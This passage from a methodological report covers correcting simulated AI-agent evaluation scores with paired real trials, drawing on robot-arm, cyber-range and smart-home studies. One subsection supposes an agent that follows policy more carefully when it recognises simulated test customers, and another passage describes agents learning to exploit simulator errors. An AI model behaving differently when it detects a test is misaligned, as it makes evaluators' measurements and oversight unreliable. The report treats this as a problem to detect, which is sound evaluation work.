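Matching the starting states within each pair mainly makes the corrected estimate more precise. If the shop compared 50 real customers with 50 unrelated simulated ones, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to about 9.2 points. Some things, such as a customer's mood, can't be copied. The correction still accounts for them, as long as the copies leave out the same things in the paired and the additional runs.

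The method treats the real results as the truth, so any error in scoring them carries over to the estimate. Simulated results can be scored more crudely, as long as the scoring stays the same throughout. Badithela and colleagues scored a real grasp 0.25 if it slipped, a grade their simulator did not have, and the correction accounted for the difference. Using one scale for both would probably have raised the correlation between real and simulated scores.

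Developers also shouldn't use the same pairs to improve the simulator and to correct it. If they adjusted the simulated customers until the agent succeeded in 29 of the 50 paired runs, matching the real trials, the measured discrepancy would be zero even if the simulator were no more accurate for other customers. Angelopoulos and colleagues require predictions that don't depend on the data used to correct them, so the shop would need new pairs after each adjustment.

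Even when these conditions are met, the method corrects the score without improving the simulator. The shop would learn that its agent succeeds with about 60 per cent of customers. To learn that disputes cause most of the trouble, it would have to run enough pairs to correct each group separately. Similarly, pairs from a military exercise can correct a score only for other exercises run under the same rules.

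The agent must also be the same in every run. The discrepancy of minus 20 points was measured on one version of the shop's agent, with its particular instructions and tools. A company that releases a new version every month would have to run 50 new paired trials each time, unless it had reason to believe the old correction still applied.

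## Whether a calibration still holds for a new agent

The shop could avoid new paired trials for the next version of its agent by assuming that the discrepancy will again be minus 20 points. With several past agents, it would take their average discrepancy $\bar d$ and predict

$$\hat R_{\text{new}}=S_{\text{new}}+\bar d$$

If the new version succeeds with 85 per cent of simulated customers, the prediction is 65 per cent. More trials with the old agents would make $\bar d$ more precise, but they can't show whether that value applies to the new one.

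### A strategy that reaches the missing mechanism

In the missile example, a correction learned on agent A would take 30 hits off B's simulated result, when it should take off 150. Something similar happened with a low-cost robot arm. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five agents on the real arm and in a simulated copy, using the same 45 layouts of objects. In some tasks the arm had to drop objects into a plastic bin, and the trial failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, which matters only if an agent knocks it. The agent GR00T N1.7 got a single object into the bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. Hickok largely attributes the low real success rates on these tasks to the bin's weight. Over all tasks, the simulator overstated one agent's success by 9 points and two others' by 31.

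A fault in a simulator's physics can also affect only some actions. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics program that sometimes detected a collision between an object and a thin container wall when the two were not touching. The program then threw the object out at several metres per second, and the test recorded a failure by the agent. After the researchers repaired the program, the agent LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 trials on five container tasks, up from 89. On 39 other tasks, its successes hardly changed, going from 721 to 719 of 780. A correction learned on those 39 tasks would have been close to zero and would have missed the nine-point error on the container tasks.

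The repair also changed which of five agents ranked first, and the new ranking matched the one on a real robot. But such faults don't always affect rankings. On another simulated test, removing the trials with false collisions didn't change the order of eight agents.

### Agents that learn the simulator's errors

Training in a simulator rewards any behaviour that scores well there, even if it works only because of an error in the simulator. Kadian and colleagues' robots, for example, learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. A correction learned from agents trained elsewhere would not account for this.

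*Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) compares two robot footballers, one trained in a simple simulator and the other in a more detailed one. In simulation, the first succeeded in 77 of 100 trials and the second in 62. On real robots, the first succeeded in 7 of 10 and the second in 9. Ten real trials each are too few to establish that the ranking reversed. If both had a true success rate of 80 per cent, the second would still finish at least two successes ahead by chance about one time in five.

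The error can also grow as training continues. In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), researchers trained navigation agents for legged robots and tested them with a different simulator or movement controller. Performance always fell, and in all but one case it fell further after more training. The comparisons were between simulated settings, but they suggest that a correction learned on an early version of an agent may be too small for a later one.

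Making the simulator more accurate doesn't necessarily help. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator, a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. The original had produced agents able to walk. All 18 copies predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced agents that failed in a separate physics program.

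Such failures might occur because the network that determines whether the simulated robot has fallen was trained only on true states, never on the simulator's predictions. An agent could therefore find movements that the simulator wrongly classifies as safe. Singh used no real robot and built the physics program for the final test by hand, so some failures could come from errors in that program.

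### Agents that recognise the test

Suppose the shop's earlier agents treated simulated and real customers alike, but the new one follows the returns policy more carefully when messages are written in the unusually polite, complete sentences typical of simulated customers. Its simulated score will rise while its real success rate stays the same, so the old correction will be too small.

Models' ability to recognise tests is well documented. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts from conventional tests, and it correctly identified nearly all of them as tests. That result does not establish that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which would make a correction unreliable. Evaluators could check for such a change by giving the agent the same request twice, once in the simulated customers' style and once in a real customer's words. Trials with paid participants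 may not reveal the problem, because the agent might recognise those as tests too.

### A change of opponent

Attackers can study an agent after it is deployed and change their methods, but the data used to make a correction were collected before those changes. On Liu and colleagues' practice networks, some attacking agents altered a malicious file after antivirus software deleted it.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured how a different attacker changes defenders' results. They trained defending agents in a simulator and tested them, without further training, on a working practice network of 37 virtual machines. A program called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time while other programs imitated office staff. The defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts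 of the network. It received a penalty for every machine Lore broke into and every service its own actions made unavailable.

The researchers ran 134 sessions and compared two trained agents with a fixed rule that reacts to every alert, a defender that does nothing, and five people experienced in reading security logs. Lore either took the fastest route to the payroll machine or explored more randomly. The table shows average scores with the simulated staff present, where lower is better.

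| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with some wrong alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing cost less than using either agent, because the agents interrupted services more than the attack justified. Against the exploring attacker, the agent trained with wrong alerts did better than doing nothing. A change of attacker may well reverse the ranking here, though the agent's lead is uncertain because its costs varied widely between sessions. The researchers chose when to switch attackers, so the experiment does not show how quickly a real attacker would adapt.

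The experiment also shows the effect of leaving alert errors out of training. Office work on the practice network set off false alerts, and the agent trained with perfect alerts reacted to far too many of them. It had the highest cost against both attackers. Adding false and missed alerts to the simulator, at a rate of 1 per cent each, cut the cost by more than half against the direct attacker and by about 40 per cent against the exploring one.

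Other differences remained between the simulator and the practice network. In the simulator, a defender could block the attacker completely, but on the practice network, the machine where Lore started lacked monitoring software by mistake, so the defenders could neither see it nor act on it.

The practice network is more realistic than the simulator, but it still simplifies a real organisation. Its staff follow schedules, its attacker is a program with two settings, and the cost formula reduces an organisation's needs to one number. Faults in the network can also make an agent look better than it is. During some early sessions a fault left Lore harmless, and the researchers at first credited the defenders. They found the fault only when they noticed how well the defender that did nothing was performing. Nyberg and colleagues say their approach is still far from practical for a real organisation.

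### SimVerity's predictions in a smart home

Zhan and colleagues tried to predict which simulated passes would become failures in a real home. Their method, SimVerity, repeats the same commands in three set-ups and applies the same checks to the results. The first is SimuHome, a smart-home simulator. The second connects Home Assistant, a program that controls real homes, to virtual devices. The third is a live home with real lights and door sensors, and a camera to check what the lights do.

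Most trials used fixed lists of commands instead of a live agent. In each of 240 trials with lights, SimuHome gave a pass on all four of these questions.

| Question | Failures in the real home, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Was the change complete when the command returned? | 240 |
| Did the software report the right state at the chosen moment? | 20 |
| Could the camera see the change at that moment? | 42 |
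| Was the light in the right state once it had settled? | 0 |

The share of simulated passes that failed in reality therefore ranged from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the question. All the failures the camera recorded came from switching a light off and checking it within a quarter of a second. Such a delay is harmless for a light, but an agent that checks too early might also wrongly conclude that a heater is off.

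The researchers then let two agents choose the commands. One, based on DeepSeek-R1, wrote a plan before acting and took the expected actions in all 32 trials. Its failures on the four questions numbered 32, 4, 12 and 0, broadly the same pattern. The other, based on gpt-oss-20b, alternated between reasoning and acting, and took the expected actions in 23 of 32 trials. This was below the 80 per cent minimum the researchers had set in advance, so they reported no failure rate for it. After they replaced the second agent's model and the service that ran it, the same program took all the expected actions in simulation.

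SimVerity also gives no verdict when the evidence is missing or poor. Before each session, the camera must pass a check that it can tell whether a light is on or off. It failed in some sessions because of midday sun or fading light at dusk. The camera was also too slow to show which of several lights had changed first, which caused 20 abstentions among 1,090 results. The method leaves abstentions out of the failure rate but reports how many there were, so that missing evidence doesn't count as agreement. When the evidence is good, SimVerity either clears the simulated pass or, if passes of that kind have failed in the home, refers the case for further checks.

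To predict failures, SimVerity sorts past trials into classes by question, type of action and chain of devices. If $k$ of $n$ passes in a class failed in the home, the estimated risk for that class is

$$\hat r=\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+1}$$

so three failures in ten give a risk of 0.32. The researchers fixed these estimates and then tested them on a chain of devices that they had not yet measured in the real home, in which a door sensor controls a lamp. The passes here came from Home Assistant with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

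They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always predicts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Basis of the prediction | First test, 36 trials | Second test, 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the pass (1 per cent risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
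| Past failure rate by chain and timing | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Past delays of each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity | 0.111 | 0.088 |

SimVerity beat the simple failure rate in all 11 sessions, but in the second test it lost to the record of device delays in seven of eight sessions. The researchers ran that test in one day with curtains controlling the light, and six of the eight sessions gave identical results. So the 11 wins are weaker evidence than 11 independent wins would be.

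These tests held out a chain of devices within one home, not an agent. The planning agent's failures followed a similar pattern, but Zhan and colleagues do not compare its failure rates with those for fixed commands, because its timing started from its own last action. The predictions therefore support reusing a correction for new tasks in the same home more than for a new agent.

Two further sites show that a correction can fail badly when the equipment is different. Their software changed a device's reported state only after the device had confirmed the change, and every command there was complete when it returned, whereas no command in the first home was. Comparing SimuHome with a second simulator did not reveal SimuHome's errors either, because the two agreed on every case that both could evaluate.

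### Leaving out one agent at a time

To find out whether a correction carries over to a new agent, evaluators can treat one of their past agents as new. They calculate the average discrepancy between simulated and real results for the other agents, use it to predict the left-out agent's real result, and compare the prediction with what happened. They repeat this for every agent.

For example, one of Hickok's five robot agents, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, writes programs to move the arm and uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping. Galaxea 0.5 is also tested on its own.

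| Agent left out | Simulated success | Real success | Prediction from the other four | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 63% | −1 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 44% | −9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 37% | +13 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31% | +13 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 1% | −15 |

Ignoring the direction of the error, the corrected scores are off by about 10 points on average, compared with about 21 points for the uncorrected simulated scores. The correction removes about half the error, but it would still mislead a developer about MolmoAct2, which it predicts will almost never succeed.

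Evaluators should also report how often their intervals contain the true result. With four past agents, a standard 95 per cent interval for a fifth is

$$\hat R_{\text{new}}\pm 3.18\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac14}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the four discrepancies and 3.18 is the usual multiplier for so small a sample. All five intervals contain the real result, but only because they are so wide. They extend between 31 and 42 points either way, so the one for Galaxea 0.5 runs from 6 to 82 per cent. If the evaluators had claimed to be accurate within 10 points, they would have been right for two agents out of five. A report of this test therefore needs the width of the intervals as well as the share that succeeded.

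Five agents are also too few to check whether the intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Intervals that contained it only 70 per cent of the time would still do so for all five agents about one time in six. With 45 layouts per agent, chance alone can move each discrepancy by about 15 points either way, so some of the differences between these agents may not be real.

Related agents can make the test too easy. GPT-6.1 Sol depends on Galaxea 0.5 for grasping, so each agent's results help predict the other's. Leaving out both raises their errors only slightly, to 4 and 10 points. A company with six versions of one agent would need to leave out all six to learn how well the correction would work for a different product.

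### When an old correction may be good enough

Repeating every trial in the real world would defeat the purpose of simulation, and it is sometimes unnecessary. If two agents fail for the same reasons, and the simulator misrepresents those reasons in the same way for both, a correction learned from one agent should work for the other.

Some robot studies support applying a calibration to a new agent. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports that its simulator understated three agents' success at putting away a marker pen by 44, 40 and 32 percentage points, so the average of any two discrepancies predicts the third agent's real result to within 10 points. But this method fails for a dish-stacking task in the same simulator. Two agents succeeded every time in reality but scored 34 and 64 per cent in simulation, so adding the first agent's 66-point discrepancy to the second agent's score would predict an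 impossible success rate of 130 per cent.

The ranking may not need correcting even when the scores are wrong. *DREAM* (2026) reports a simulator that understated success but ranked three agents of different designs correctly on both tasks. Hickok's simulator also ranked all five agents correctly, although they included trained robot models and a language model that writes programs. These groups are small, but the results suggest that not every new design needs a new calibration.

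Evaluators can also check whether agents fail for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five robot agents. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt the agents' performance most, followed by new layouts. Only one simulator reproduced this order, and it also ranked the agents most accurately on average. SIMPLER, which had agreed strongly with real results in its original study, had an average rank correlation of only 0.40 here. The agents were newer, but the robot and tasks were also different, so the new agents may not be the cause of the weaker agreement.

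A reasonable policy is to reuse a correction while the conditions behind it stay the same, and to run new real trials after a change that could alter how the agent fails. Four kinds of change deserve this treatment:

| Change | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| A new model | One smart-home program took all the expected actions only after its model and serving software changed |
| New tools or equipment | Commands that were never complete on return in one home always were at two other sites |
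| A new opponent | Doing nothing beat the trained agents against one attacker but not against the other |
| New supply conditions | If Red received 20 missiles a day instead of 10, agent A's discrepancy would go from minus 30 hits to zero |

The first check after such a change can be small, though a small check will usually catch only large errors in the old correction. Suppose the correction predicts that the shop's new agent will succeed with 60 per cent of real customers. The shop tries the agent on 20 customers and decides to recalibrate if it succeeds with seven or fewer. If the prediction is right, the shop will recalibrate needlessly about 2 per cent of the time. The check will catch the error about 77 per cent of the time if the true success rate is 30 per cent, but about 13 per cent of the time if it is 50 per cent.
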